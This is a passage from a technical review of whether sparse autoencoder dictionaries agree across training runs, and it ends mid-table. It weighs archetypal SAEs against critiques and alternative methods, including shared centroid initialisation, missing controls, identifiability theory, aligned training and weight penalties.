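The table also shows that distance alone does not explain instability. Semi-NMF, whose atoms are also free, had about the same OOD score as the L1 SAE (0.430 against 0.451) but was much more stable (0.925 against 0.710). Convex NMF had a far better OOD score than semi-NMF, but its stability was less than 0.01 higher.

Across all six methods, the correlation between OOD score and stability is about −0.8. This is limited support for Fel and colleagues, because there are only six data points and the methods also differ in how they compute codes and how well they reconstruct.

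Semi-NMF shows that free atoms can be stable, so the freedom to leave the data isn't enough to cause instability. Anchoring might still make a TopK SAE more stable, since its atoms may vary for reasons that don't apply to semi-NMF. The counterexample would be weaker if the semi-NMF runs shared a starting dictionary, and Fel and colleagues don't describe how they initialised them.

Stable rank separates the stable methods from the others more cleanly than the OOD score does. Fel and colleagues also report effective rank, which is based on the entropy of the dictionary's singular values and roughly counts the directions that the atoms use appreciably. It is fairly close for the two methods, at 310 for the RA-SAE and 372 for the TopK SAE.

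The RA-SAE's dictionary, with a stable rank of 5.89 and an effective rank of 310, has one or a few dominant directions but also uses hundreds of others. The stable ranks imply that the strongest direction holds 17% of the atoms' total squared length in the RA-SAE and 0.7% in the TopK SAE.

Even if the mean activation is that dominant direction, it probably accounts for only a small part of the agreement between runs. Dead atoms don't explain it either. Only 2% of the RA-SAE's atoms were dead, and even if they all matched perfectly, leaving them out would lower the stability by less than 0.002.

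### What the seed changed

If every archetypal run starts from the same centroids, a new seed changes only the encoder and the batch order. In an ordinary SAE, a new seed normally changes the starting atoms too.

The two stability figures then measure different things. The RA-SAE dictionaries began identical, so their score of 0.927 reflects how far training separated them, while the TopK SAE's 0.542 reflects how similar training made dictionaries that began unrelated.

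Paulo and Belrose did almost the reverse, varying only the starting weights. As Brzozowski and Chung put it, the archetypal runs were never exposed to the main source of instability.

Brzozowski and Chung infer from the method and the public code that Fel and colleagues' four ImageNet runs used one set of centroids. Fel and colleagues don't say so outright, but the inference seems fairly safe. Their paper describes a single clustering of the whole dataset into 32,000 centroids, and the identity start uses the first 2,000. If each run had clustered the data again, the numbering would probably have changed. Two runs would then have shared only about 125 of their 2,000 starting points, even if the centroids were identical. A stability of 0.927 would mean that training had made two mostly unrelated sets of atoms nearly match, a remarkable result that Fel and colleagues would surely have pointed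 out.

### Runs that start apart

Brzozowski and Chung tested whether the constraint makes runs more similar by measuring the distance between two runs throughout training. They trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 20 active at a time, on layer 6 of Pythia-160m, using text from the Pile, a large public collection. The distance below is one minus the average nearest-neighbour similarity.

| Pair of runs | What differed in the starting dictionaries | Distance at the start | Distance after 50 million tokens |
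|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | every atom | high | about 0.17 |
| Archetypal SAE, centroid start | nothing | 0 | about 0 |
| Archetypal SAE, random start | the mixing weights $W$ and offsets $\Lambda$, but not the centroids | about 0.88 | about 0.35 |

Two random dictionaries of this size are about 0.87 apart, so the TopK runs presumably began near that value. The archetypal runs with a random start moved towards each other, but they ended twice as far apart as the TopK runs.

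Brzozowski and Chung describe this as convergence at roughly half the rate. That's reasonable if distance decays exponentially, but readers could easily take it to mean half the progress. The archetypal runs closed about 60% of the initial gap, and the TopK runs about 80%. The constraint did not speed up convergence by either measure, although we would expect it to if runs stayed apart mainly because their atoms were free to leave the data.

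They also call the reversal "decisive", which is too strong. They trained one pair of runs per condition, at one layer of one model, with default hyperparameters. The runs were also short, at 50 million tokens. Fel and colleagues' DINOv2 SAEs saw 250 times as many activations. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training of GPT-2 SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable atoms fell early on and then levelled off at around 8%. Fifty million tokens is near the low end of that range, where a method that learns slowly may still be catching up.

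The random start is a bigger problem. If the random mixing weights spread over all 4,096 centroids, each atom starts at an average of many centroids rather than at a single one, and that average is a very short vector. The offset $\Lambda$, which could be up to one unit long in this experiment, may then have determined much of the atom's direction. The initial distance of 0.88 fits this, since two sets of random directions would give the same distance.

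So this condition probably removed the near-data start along with the shared start. It shows that the archetypal parameterisation can bring atoms together from almost random directions, but more slowly than ordinary training does. It doesn't test what happens when two runs begin at *different* points near the data. The slower convergence, like the worse reconstruction, is probably because training moves the atoms indirectly, through the weights on the centroids.

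The flat line at zero for the centroid start is also hard to interpret. If two runs have the same starting atoms, encoder and batches, they are identical, and the distance stays at zero whatever the method. Brzozowski and Chung write that they vary the initialisation between seeds, but they don't specify whether the encoders or batches differed in this experiment. If either did, the atoms must have barely moved or moved in step. In their other experiment on the same layer, described below, archetypal runs with a common start ended with a matched distance of 0.170, so a shared start doesn't always keep the distance at zero.

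### Removing the constraint

In their other experiment, Brzozowski and Chung kept the shared start and removed the constraint. They adapted Fel and colleagues' public notebook, which uses DINOv2 activations for images of rabbits, then repeated the experiment on layer 6 of Pythia-160m with text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They centred the activations in both settings and trained for 20 passes. The distances below come from one-to-one Hungarian matching.

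| Condition | Starting atoms in the two runs | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 R² | Pythia distance | Pythia R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | different random directions | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal SAE | same centroids | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Archetypal SAE with the projection disabled | same centroids | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |
| TopK SAE started at centroids | same centroids | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

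The last two rows are identical because they describe the same model. To disable the projection, Brzozowski and Chung froze $W$, removed the limit on $\Lambda$ and started $\Lambda$ at the centroids, which, as they note, turns $\Lambda$ into an ordinary free dictionary. The experiment therefore has three distinct conditions, and the exact match between the last two rows checks the code but adds no evidence.

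Brzozowski and Chung are less clear than they should be about what differed between the two runs of a pair, apart from the starting atoms. They reset the random seed before each run so that differences in encoder weights wouldn't affect the comparison between conditions. But runs that started from the same centroids still ended with different atoms, so something else must have varied within each pair. It was presumably the batch order, which they mention when interpreting the result, and perhaps also the encoder.

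Starting free TopK SAEs from the same centroids reduces the distance between them from 0.433 to 0.068 on DINOv2 and from 0.200 to 0.112 on Pythia. Adding the archetypal constraint to the same start makes the runs agree less. On DINOv2, the distance more than triples. On Pythia, the archetypal SAE is only slightly more stable than TopK SAEs that started in random directions, and it explains 18 percentage points less of the variance.

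This is strong evidence that the constraint itself does not produce the agreement, at least at this scale. The evidence could be even stronger than it looks, because the experimental design favours the archetypal SAE over the randomly started one, and the archetypal SAE still gains little on Pythia.

Some of the extra drift may come from clipping and rescaling the mixing weights, which can quickly move an atom off its starting centroid. A better projection might keep archetypal runs closer together, but it would do so by preserving their initialization, so it would be little evidence about whether runs with different starts converge.

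### How well the small experiment matches the large one

We can compare these figures with Fel and colleagues' ImageNet results by subtracting their stability scores from one to get distances. This gives 0.458 for their TopK SAE and 0.073 for their RA-SAE. Brzozowski and Chung's randomly initialized TopK SAE has a similar distance to Fel and colleagues' TopK SAE, at 0.433, but their archetypal SAE is well above the RA-SAE, at 0.243.

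The archetypal SAE also reconstructs much worse in the rabbit experiment, where it explains 54% of the variance, than on ImageNet, where it explains 89%. The ordinary TopK SAE drops by a similar amount, from 90% to 57%, so the constraint isn't the only cause. The rabbit experiment used activations from one class of image, which are a small and unusual dataset, and far fewer training steps. Brzozowski and Chung therefore tested a weaker archetypal SAE than the one that produced the published result, and the constraint might do less harm in a full-sized run.

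Their free SAE with a centroid start, at 0.068, is almost exactly as stable as the published RA-SAE. The match could be a coincidence, and the datasets are too different to conclude that a shared start accounts for the whole ImageNet result. Training a TopK SAE from shared centroids on all of ImageNet would settle the question, since Fel and colleagues' R² and stability figures are already available for comparison.

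Agreement between runs from a shared start is also ambiguous, because the atoms may have hardly moved or may have moved a long way together. Suppose both runs turn an atom by an angle $\theta$ from the common start, in unrelated directions. Their final cosine similarity is about $\cos^2\theta$, so a distance of 0.068 corresponds to a turn of about 15 degrees in each run. If the data pushed both runs the same way, the atoms could have turned much further and still ended just as close.

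The final agreement would reflect training only in the second case. Brzozowski and Chung don't report how far the atoms moved from the centroids. They suggest that centroids lie in dense regions of the data, so atoms have less distance to travel and training is less sensitive to batch order. If that's right, starting near the data helps for reasons beyond giving the runs a shared starting point, which is close to what Fel and colleagues argued.

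### The code audit

In the public notebook and library, Brzozowski and Chung did not find the standardisation that Fel and colleagues describe or any centring, before k-means or during training.

The paper's appendix concludes only that the stability figures in the notebook lack the step. The main text is less careful and says this of the reported figures in general, which the audit can't establish because the ImageNet runs may have used other code. If the activations had kept their mean, that would easily explain the dominant direction in the published RA-SAE dictionary. But centred activations can also vary much more in one direction than in others, so the dominant direction doesn't prove that the mean was kept.

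Brzozowski and Chung centred their data, so their own tables don't depend on this point. They say their main conclusion would hold even with Fel and colleagues' preferred preprocessing, and this is correct as far as the shared start is concerned.

They also object to standardisation itself. The individual coordinates of a language model's residual stream have no special meaning, so dividing each by its own standard deviation is arbitrary. They argue that this makes the archetypal hull depend on the choice of coordinates, which is only partly true. Stretching the axes moves the data and the hull together, so a point that was a weighted average of activations is still the same weighted average afterwards. But stretching does change the angles between atoms, the clusters that k-means finds and the effect of a fixed $\delta$. These all affect the OOD score and stability, so the objection still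 matters for the measurements.

### The missing controls

Fel and colleagues changed too many things at once to show whether the constraint itself makes runs agree. Brzozowski and Chung tested the constraint separately from the initialization, but their centroid initialization could produce agreement either because both runs share it or because it lies near the data. They tested no condition with only one of these properties.

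| Starting atoms | Same in both runs? | Near the data? | Free atoms | Archetypal atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, drawn for each run | no | no | tested | tested in the trajectory experiment only |
| Random, drawn once | yes | no | not tested | not tested |
| Centroids, computed once | yes | yes | tested | tested |
| Centroids, computed for each run | no | yes | not tested | not tested |

The easiest condition to add would be a shared random start, with two TopK SAEs trained from the same random dictionary but with different encoders and batches. The results could then be compared with the 0.068 and 0.112 from shared centroids. If the runs agreed just as well, closeness to the data would have played no part. If they ended far apart, the centroids must have contributed something besides being shared.

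If lazy training turns atoms by no more than 37 degrees from their random starts, in unrelated directions, two runs from the same random dictionary would still end with an average similarity of at least 0.64. That is higher than the 0.542 of the published TopK SAE. A shared start could therefore produce a good deal of agreement between atoms that are nowhere near the data.

To test the reverse case, one could start each run with different atoms that are all near the data. Each run could compute its own centroids, but k-means may return similar ones each time, so one would also have to measure how far apart the runs start. Starting from randomly sampled activations would be cleaner, since two samples from 250 million would have almost no activations in common.

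Archetypal SAEs also allow a more precise version of this test. With 32,000 centroids and 2,000 atoms, one could keep the same centroids but shuffle their order for each run. Both runs would then have the same hull and every atom would start on a centroid, but about 94% of the starting points would differ. If the runs still converged, and more closely than free SAEs from the same shuffled starts, that would be good evidence that the constraint stabilises training. Brzozowski and Chung's trajectory experiment used as many centroids as atoms, so shuffling would only have renumbered the same starting dictionary.

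None of these tests needs much new code, because the software already lets users choose the points from which it builds atoms. The example in the Kempner Institute's *Archetypal Sparse Autoencoders (TopK & Jump)*, a documentation page for Fel and colleagues' library, accepts either k-means centroids or sampled activations. A user who samples new activations for each run may get far less stability than the published results, because the starting atoms would differ between runs. The page describes the constraint as stabilising training but doesn't mention that the choice of points could matter.

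Another useful control would be to train SAEs from a shared centroid start on activations from an untrained network. This would show how much agreement the start can create without any learned structure. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from a GPT-2 with random weights and found that few atoms reappeared between runs, even though automatically generated descriptions of the atoms could still score well. Their result supports the idea that agreement between separately initialised runs depends on structure that the network has learned. If archetypal runs still scored above 0.9 on an untrained network, the score would be useless as evidence that their atoms are real features.

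Brzozowski and Chung also never report an OOD score. Their free SAEs may have stayed close to the data after starting there, in which case the most stable condition in their table would be one with nearby atoms. It is equally possible that the atoms left the data and still agreed across runs. The first outcome would support Fel and colleagues' hypothesis, while the second would count against it. Computing OOD scores for the existing dictionaries could distinguish the two.

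As of October 2026, Fel and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply, and no independent group appears to have repeated either set of experiments. The criticism therefore rests on one image class, one language-model layer and essentially one set of hyperparameters. Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge these limits and allow that longer training or other settings could change how the conditions rank. They have also proposed their own method for making SAEs more stable, called aligned training, which works on the relation between encoder and decoder and doesn't anchor the atoms to the data.

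### Distance and reappearance atom by atom

All comparisons so far are between whole dictionaries trained in different ways. If the hypothesis is right, then within a single dictionary, atoms far from the data should be less likely to reappear in another run. One could test this on ordinary SAEs with different random starts, which avoids the problem of the shared start.

Neither Fel and colleagues nor Brzozowski and Chung report such a test, and it isn't clear that anyone has done it. Gerasimov and colleagues have most of what the test requires, including a reappearance rate for each atom. Their runs differed only in initialisation, because every SAE saw the activations in the same order. Their main analyses compare reappearance with how often an atom fires, what text activates it and how much it contributes to reconstruction, but not with its distance from the nearest activation.

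One result from Gerasimov and colleagues suggests that position matters. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict from an atom's direction alone whether it would almost never reappear. The classifier reached an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 0.67 to 0.73, depending on the cutoff, and did nearly as well on atoms from other runs. For comparison, labelling every atom unstable would score about 0.18 in the main setup, where about a tenth of the atoms were unstable by the usual cutoff.

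Unstable atoms therefore tend to point into the same region of activation space in every run. That's compatible with Fel and colleagues' hypothesis if the region contains few activations. But a linear classifier only measures how far an atom points along one direction. It would work just as well if the region were full of activations that many different sets of atoms could describe equally well.

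A direct test would have to account for how often atoms fire. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, unstable atoms fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. An atom that fires more often has more chances to dominate at least one activation, which would lower its OOD score even if distance had no effect on stability. The test would therefore compare atoms with similar firing rates to see whether those nearer the data still reappear more often. Measuring the density of activations around each atom, as well as its OOD score, would also be useful.

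## Other causes of disagreement between runs, and methods aimed at them

Two runs can learn different atoms even if every atom lies close to the data. The cause could be the sparsity rule, a mismatch between the numbers of atoms and features, or a subspace that many sets of atoms describe equally well. The encoder may add to the disagreement. Researchers have proposed remedies for most of these causes, and none of the remedies anchors atoms to activations.

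### The sparsity rule

Paulo and Belrose's figure of 30% shared atoms comes from their largest SAE. Two runs with 32,768 atoms each, trained on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160m, shared 42%. They then trained seven more SAEs on the same data, and about 35% of the atoms in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. As runs were added, the decline in this share was fitted better by a curve that levels off above zero than by one that falls to zero, so further runs would probably keep producing new atoms.

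Song and colleagues report much better agreement, with an average similarity of 0.80 between runs for TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms trained on the residual stream of Pythia-160m. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more between runs than TopK SAEs on GPT-2, even at the same sparsity, while Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia.

Part of the gap between 30% and 0.80 comes from how agreement was measured, since 0.80 is an average that includes partial matches and Paulo and Belrose's strict count leaves them out. Song and colleagues also used a dictionary one-eighth the size of the one trained on Llama. For each type of SAE, they tried several settings and kept the one whose runs agreed best, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to a typical value.

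Dead and rare atoms probably explain the disagreement over L1. Song and colleagues note that their L1 SAE had a larger share of very rarely active atoms, which lowered its average. Brzozowski and Chung found that 20% of atoms were dead at a dictionary size of 4,096. If an L1 SAE has that share of dead atoms, and they match only at a chance level of about 0.15, its average is 0.75 even when the live atoms match at 0.9. This is below the TopK SAE's 0.80.

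Gerasimov and colleagues compared types of SAE on GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms. They call an atom unstable if it reappears in at most 5% of the other runs, and stable if it reappears in at least 95%.

| SAE | Average active atoms | Explained variance | Unstable atoms | Stable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
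| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

(Another table in the paper gives 8.0% and 44.7% for TopK at this layer and size, so the shares are uncertain by several points.)

A dead atom that stays at its random initialization would count as unstable, so this L1 SAE must have had almost none. Fel and colleagues' SAEs had no dead atoms on DINOv2, and there too the L1 version was more stable than TopK. L1 seems to give better agreement between runs when dead atoms are absent, but worse reconstruction.

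A larger $k$ also makes runs agree less, according to work by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues. This fits the earlier example with two data points, where an L1 penalty or $k = 1$ left only one solution. Neither group measured how far atoms were from the data, so distant atoms could explain the instability, but a looser sparsity rule could also simply allow more equally good dictionaries, near the data or not.

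Sparsity could also account for much of the instability that Fel and colleagues found on DINOv2, where their TopK SAE had 2,000 atoms and about 200 active at a time. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the same model with 4,096 atoms and 40 active. Their atoms were free and each run had its own seed, yet the average similarity was 0.836, compared with Fel and colleagues' 0.542. This closes about three quarters of the gap to the relaxed archetypal SAE, which scored 0.927. The two training recipes differ in other ways, such as the scaling of the activations, so the smaller $k$ may not be the main reason for the improvement, but the result shows that free atoms can agree fairly well on DINOv2.

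### Too many or too few atoms

Song and colleagues argue that a TopK SAE should learn the same dictionary every time under ideal conditions. Their argument uses the spark condition, under which no two different codes with at most $k$ nonzero entries give the same weighted sum of atoms. If two dictionaries satisfy this condition and both reconstruct a sufficiently varied dataset exactly with $k$ atoms per activation, a theorem from the older literature on dictionary learning implies that they are identical apart from the order and scaling of their atoms.

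An atom's distance from the data doesn't appear in the theorem. If the theorem's conditions hold, a correct atom far from every activation is as reproducible as one that matches an activation exactly.

The conditions are demanding, however. For a dictionary with $m$ atoms, the theorem uses a dataset of

$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

activations. With 16,384 atoms and only two active at a time, this is already $3.6 \times 10^{16}$. Real SAEs also never reconstruct their data exactly. The theorem shows that reproducible dictionaries are possible in principle, but it can't explain a particular score such as 0.80.

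Song and colleagues built synthetic data from 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time, and gave each SAE exactly 16 atoms. The TopK SAE nearly recovered the true features, with an average similarity of 0.97. The L1 SAE reached only 0.63, which is little better than chance in so few dimensions.

Agreement fell when the number of atoms differed from the number of features, as in the test described earlier with 160 atoms for 80 features. Having too few atoms was worse than having too many. With 80 atoms for 800 features, the dictionaries matched the features at 0.75 and each other at 0.60.

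Uneven frequencies can produce a shortage even in a large dictionary, because common features take most of the atoms. In another synthetic experiment, Song and colleagues divided 800 features into ten groups of 80 and made the groups progressively rarer. If group $i$ supplies a share $p_i$ of the data, the number of atoms it received was roughly

$$D_i = m\,\frac{p_i^{1.4}}{\sum_j p_j^{1.4}}$$

With 80 atoms and group frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the formula assigns about 38 atoms to the most common group and one or two to the rarest. The rarest group's 80 features must then share those atoms, and different runs may combine the features differently.

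A dictionary can have too many or too few atoms without any atom being far from the data. A spare atom can duplicate a real feature. When there are too few atoms, one that represents several features may be a blend of them, and a blend can be closer to the activations than any single feature, as in the earlier example of 20 features that always appear together.

Nobody knows how many features a real network has, which makes it hard to apply the obvious remedy of choosing a dictionary of the right size. The evidence on how size affects stability is also mixed. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between runs with larger dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the number of atoms from 16,384 to 65,536, the share of unstable atoms rose from 6.2% to 46.8% on one layer of Pythia-160m but fell from 21.9% to 8.8% on one layer of GPT-2. On Gemma-2-2B, the share was at most 4.2% in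 every setting they tried.

### Different atoms in the same subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable atoms are different descriptions of the same region of activation space. Each of their 96 runs on GPT-2 used $k = 64$ and one billion tokens. They picked one run as the reference and estimated the probability that each of its atoms reappears as

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{r=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos(D_i, D^{(r)}_j) \geq 0.7\right\}$$

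where $D^{(r)}$ is the dictionary of run $r$, and the term in the sum is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. An unstable atom therefore has a match in at most four of the 95 other runs, and a stable one in at least 91.

The unstable atoms contribute little. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing a set of stable atoms with removing four times as many unstable ones, to allow for the unstable atoms' lower firing rate. Removing the stable atoms still damaged reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more.

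Unstable atoms also tend to respond to spelling. Among atoms with reasonably accurate automatic descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions for unstable atoms and 11.3% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the unstable atoms of different runs occupy the same region by computing the directions along which those atoms vary most. The leading directions from one run accounted for another run's unstable atoms almost as well as that run's own leading directions did. The unstable atoms also used fewer dimensions than equally large sets of stable atoms. Their effective rank was 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable sets.

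An atom can lie exactly on the data and still be unstable, because a different set of atoms may reconstruct the data equally well. Suppose some activations fill a plane evenly in all directions. Three atoms 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point in the plane, with at most two active at a time. Rotating all three by 60 degrees works just as well, but each atom's nearest counterpart in the old set then has a cosine similarity of only 0.5. All six atoms point exactly along activations and have an OOD score of 0.

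An L1 penalty wouldn't help here, because rotation doesn't change the total code. The archetypal constraint wouldn't help either, because the convex hull contains atoms in every direction of the plane. Starting both runs from the same three atoms could make them agree, but that choice of atoms would be arbitrary.

The synthetic model in Gerasimov and colleagues' paper is a larger version of this situation. It has 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty point in general directions, and the other 20 lie in one plane. Each data point is the sum of eight features with equal strength. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on these data, the atoms for the 80 general features reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The subspace learned for these 20 features was still more similar between runs than expected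 by chance.

The SAEs evidently found the plane containing the 20 features but not the features' directions within it. This makes it plausible that many unstable atoms in real SAEs also describe real variation in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove every unstable atom arises this way.

Their result also doesn't settle how close the atoms were to individual activations, which they didn't measure. The shared region in GPT-2 has an effective rank of about 450 to 500, so atoms could lie in it and still be nearly perpendicular to every activation. Even a random 500-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space would contain 65% of an atom's squared length on average.

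The overlap may also have a less interesting cause, the covariance of the activations. Two sets of random vectors drawn with that covariance would have few individual matches, but both would concentrate in the same high-variance directions. Korznikov and colleagues' covariance-matched dictionaries have this property before any training. Comparing unstable atoms with such random vectors would show how much of the shared subspace comes from learned structure.

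To make features more stable, Gerasimov and colleagues pool the atoms of several SAEs. They discard any atom with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool, keep the 16,384 atoms that reappear most often, and briefly train a new SAE initialised with them. The new SAE had fewer unstable atoms than an ordinary SAE and explained nearly as much variance. Its scores rose slightly on two standard benchmarks and fell on two others. During the brief training, some atoms moved towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

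Pooling also gives an SAE a chosen starting dictionary, but this choice is better supported than a set of centroids because several runs found the starting atoms independently, so their agreement reflects the data. The main drawback is having to train several SAEs to get one. In the abstract of the conference version, Gerasimov and colleagues suggest keeping the original SAE and trusting only the atoms that reappear across runs. This takes less compute, but it also needs extra runs.

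They left archetypal SAEs out of their comparison because they couldn't get competitive reconstruction from them on text activations. This is consistent with the poor reconstruction that Brzozowski and Chung measured on Pythia.

### Different codes from the same dictionary

Even if two runs learn identical dictionaries, they may describe the same activation with different atoms. For example, a dictionary might have four atoms in a plane, pointing along (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). The activation (3, 3) is three times (1, 0) plus three times (0, 1), but it is also the sum of (2, 1) and (1, 2). Both descriptions are exact and use two atoms, so reconstruction error does not favor either. The ambiguity would remain even if each atom had activations lying exactly along it.

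Nelson and colleagues generalise this in an impossibility theorem. They construct a dictionary for which, given any continuous encoder, there is another encoder that reconstructs the data equally well but uses different atoms on some of it. A stable dictionary therefore doesn't guarantee stable codes, which matters to anyone who interprets an atom by looking at the inputs that activate it.

The theorem shows only that a bad dictionary exists, which is weaker than the abstract's claim that the theory shows SAEs to be "highly unstable". All the atoms in this dictionary lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace, where $k$ is the number of active atoms. With $k = 40$ and 768-dimensional activations, such a dictionary couldn't reconstruct anything outside a 40-dimensional subspace, so training would be unlikely to produce it.

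To rule out this kind of ambiguity, Nelson and colleagues use a condition called approximate restricted isometry. In plain terms, the atoms that fire on any two activations should, taken together, be close to perpendicular. More precisely, let $S$ be the set of atoms that fire on at least one of the two. For any code $z$ that uses only atoms in $S$,

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \leq \|zD\|^2 \leq (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

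When $\delta$ is small, two different codes can't give nearly the same sum. The four atoms in the plane fail the condition because some combinations of them cancel completely. The classical version of the condition covers every possible set of $k$ atoms, which is far too many to check, whereas the approximate version covers only the sets that occur.

Their second theorem is that two SAEs that both meet this condition and reconstruct well have nearly the same atoms and codes. The difference goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. The theorem also requires varied codes, which excludes hierarchies. If a labrador atom fires only when a dog atom does, any two activations that share the labrador atom also share the dog atom, which breaks the assumption. After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues checked the proof by computer, found that another of their assumptions about variety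 was too weak, and replaced it with a stronger one.

The identifiable SAE (iSAE) changes a TopK SAE in two ways. It uses a rule called AbsTopK, which keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values and lets them be negative, so it no longer needs separate atoms for a direction and its opposite. It also adds a penalty on the squared cosine similarities between atoms that fire together or come close to firing. A second version, iSAE-ME, computes the code in five steps instead of one.

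| SAE | Pythia-160m: dictionary similarity | Pythia-160m: code overlap | DINOv2: dictionary similarity | DINOv2: code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| AbsTopK alone | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| iSAE | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

Code overlap is the number of matched atoms that fire in both runs divided by the number that fire in either. A TopK SAE on Pythia has a dictionary similarity of 0.813 but a code overlap of only 0.398, so runs can learn fairly similar dictionaries and still differ in which atoms fire for a given activation.

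Most of the improvement comes from allowing negative codes. Adding the penalty slightly lowers dictionary similarity on both models and improves code overlap only on DINOv2. The multistep encoder reconstructs best, but its dictionary similarity and code overlap are both lower than an ordinary TopK SAE's. Nelson and colleagues suspect it is harder to optimise.

The synthetic results look much better, with dictionary similarity rising from 0.606 for TopK to 0.999 for iSAE-ME. But about half of the true code entries in these data were negative, and an ordinary TopK SAE needs two opposite atoms to represent a feature that can be positive or negative. It therefore needed 8,192 atoms for the 4,096 features but had only 4,096.

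The penalty makes the atoms closer to orthogonal. An atom's squared cosine similarities with the other 79 atoms in its set add up to 0.183 on average for the TopK SAE on Pythia and 0.114 for the iSAE, compared with about 0.10 for random directions. But the theorem depends on the worst combination of atoms, and even 80 random directions in 768 dimensions need a $\delta$ of about 0.75. The squared reconstruction errors were also far from zero, between 0.15 and 0.24 on activations of length one. The theorem therefore can't guarantee much about these SAEs.

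Nothing in the method keeps atoms near the data, and pushing atoms apart could move some of them away from it. Nelson and colleagues don't report how far the atoms are from the data. Measuring this would need the absolute cosine similarity, because an atom and its negation are interchangeable when codes can be negative.

### Aligning the encoder with the decoder

Brzozowski and Chung blame the loose relation between an atom and the encoder direction $w_i$ that decides when it fires. Suppose that an activation is $c$ times atom $D_i$ and only this atom fires. Ignoring constant offsets, the encoder computes $c\,(w_i \cdot D_i)$, which is the right weight only if $w_i \cdot D_i = 1$. Their method, aligned training, imposes this equation on every atom by computing the encoder direction as

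$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot D_i}{\|D_i\|^2}\,D_i$$

Training adjusts the free vector $a_i$ and the atom. The second term adds the multiple of the atom that makes the inner product equal one.

In ordinary SAEs, these inner products cluster near one and near zero. In one SAE on Pythia, an atom's inner product had a correlation of 0.65 with how closely the atom matched its nearest counterpart in a larger SAE. Another run would therefore often fail to find an atom with a low inner product.

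Brzozowski and Chung tested stability on Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 atoms and $k = 20$. Aligned runs were closer to each other throughout training than ordinary runs were, though they report this only in a graph. They suggest this is because the constraint removes a rotational freedom shared between encoder and decoder.

This explanation seems too strong. The constraint is a single equation per atom, so it leaves 2,303 of the 2,304 dimensions of each encoder direction free and doesn't restrict the atom's direction.

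A drop in dead atoms is a more likely explanation for at least part of the gain. Aligned training reduced their share from about 20% to almost none in L1 SAEs with 4,096 atoms, and also reduced it in large TopK SAEs. If a fifth of the atoms match only at chance, bringing them up to the level of the others could raise average similarity by about 0.15. Comparing only atoms that are active in both runs would show whether aligned training also makes live atoms more reproducible.

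Weight tying, a stricter alternative, sets each encoder direction equal to its atom. In Brzozowski and Chung's experiments, it also reduced dead atoms but made reconstruction worse. Neither method restricts where an atom can point, so both allow atoms far from the data.

### Penalising the weights

Jedryszek and Crook, in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalise large weights instead. They add

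$$\lambda\left(\|W_{\text{enc}}\|_F^2 + \|D\|_F^2\right)$$

to the loss. Since their atoms have length one, the second term is constant, and the penalty only shrinks the encoder. The cost of an encoder direction doesn't depend on how often its atom fires, so an atom that contributes little to reconstruction may not be worth keeping.

The experiments used TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms, trained on Pythia-70m with three seeds. The penalty raised the share of live atoms that pass the strict encoder-and-decoder test from under 2% to about 35%. The average nearest-neighbour similarity of live atoms rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7.

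However, with $k = 40$, the penalty reduced the number of live atoms from 16,384 to 1,699. If 35% of those are shared, that is about 600 atoms, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty. The number of shared atoms perhaps doubled, while the fraction of live atoms that were shared rose more than tenfold.

The unpenalised SAEs were also unusually unstable. By the same strict test, Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of the atoms in a larger dictionary on Pythia-160m were shared between runs. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fixing a problem that better-trained SAEs don't have.

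On images of handwritten digits, the share of live atoms that pass the strict test rose from 1.7% to 22.5%, but the average similarity over all atoms fell from 0.48 to 0.39.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly selects a better dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 atoms would learn similar features, but they leave this comparison to future work. If they are right, the result further supports the idea that surplus atoms cause disagreement. The atoms that disappeared might also have been far from the data, but Jedryszek and Crook didn't measure this.

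### What each method constrains

The figures below come from different models and measures, so they show the size of each reported change but don't rank the methods.

| Method | What it constrains | Reported change in agreement | Does it keep atoms near the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
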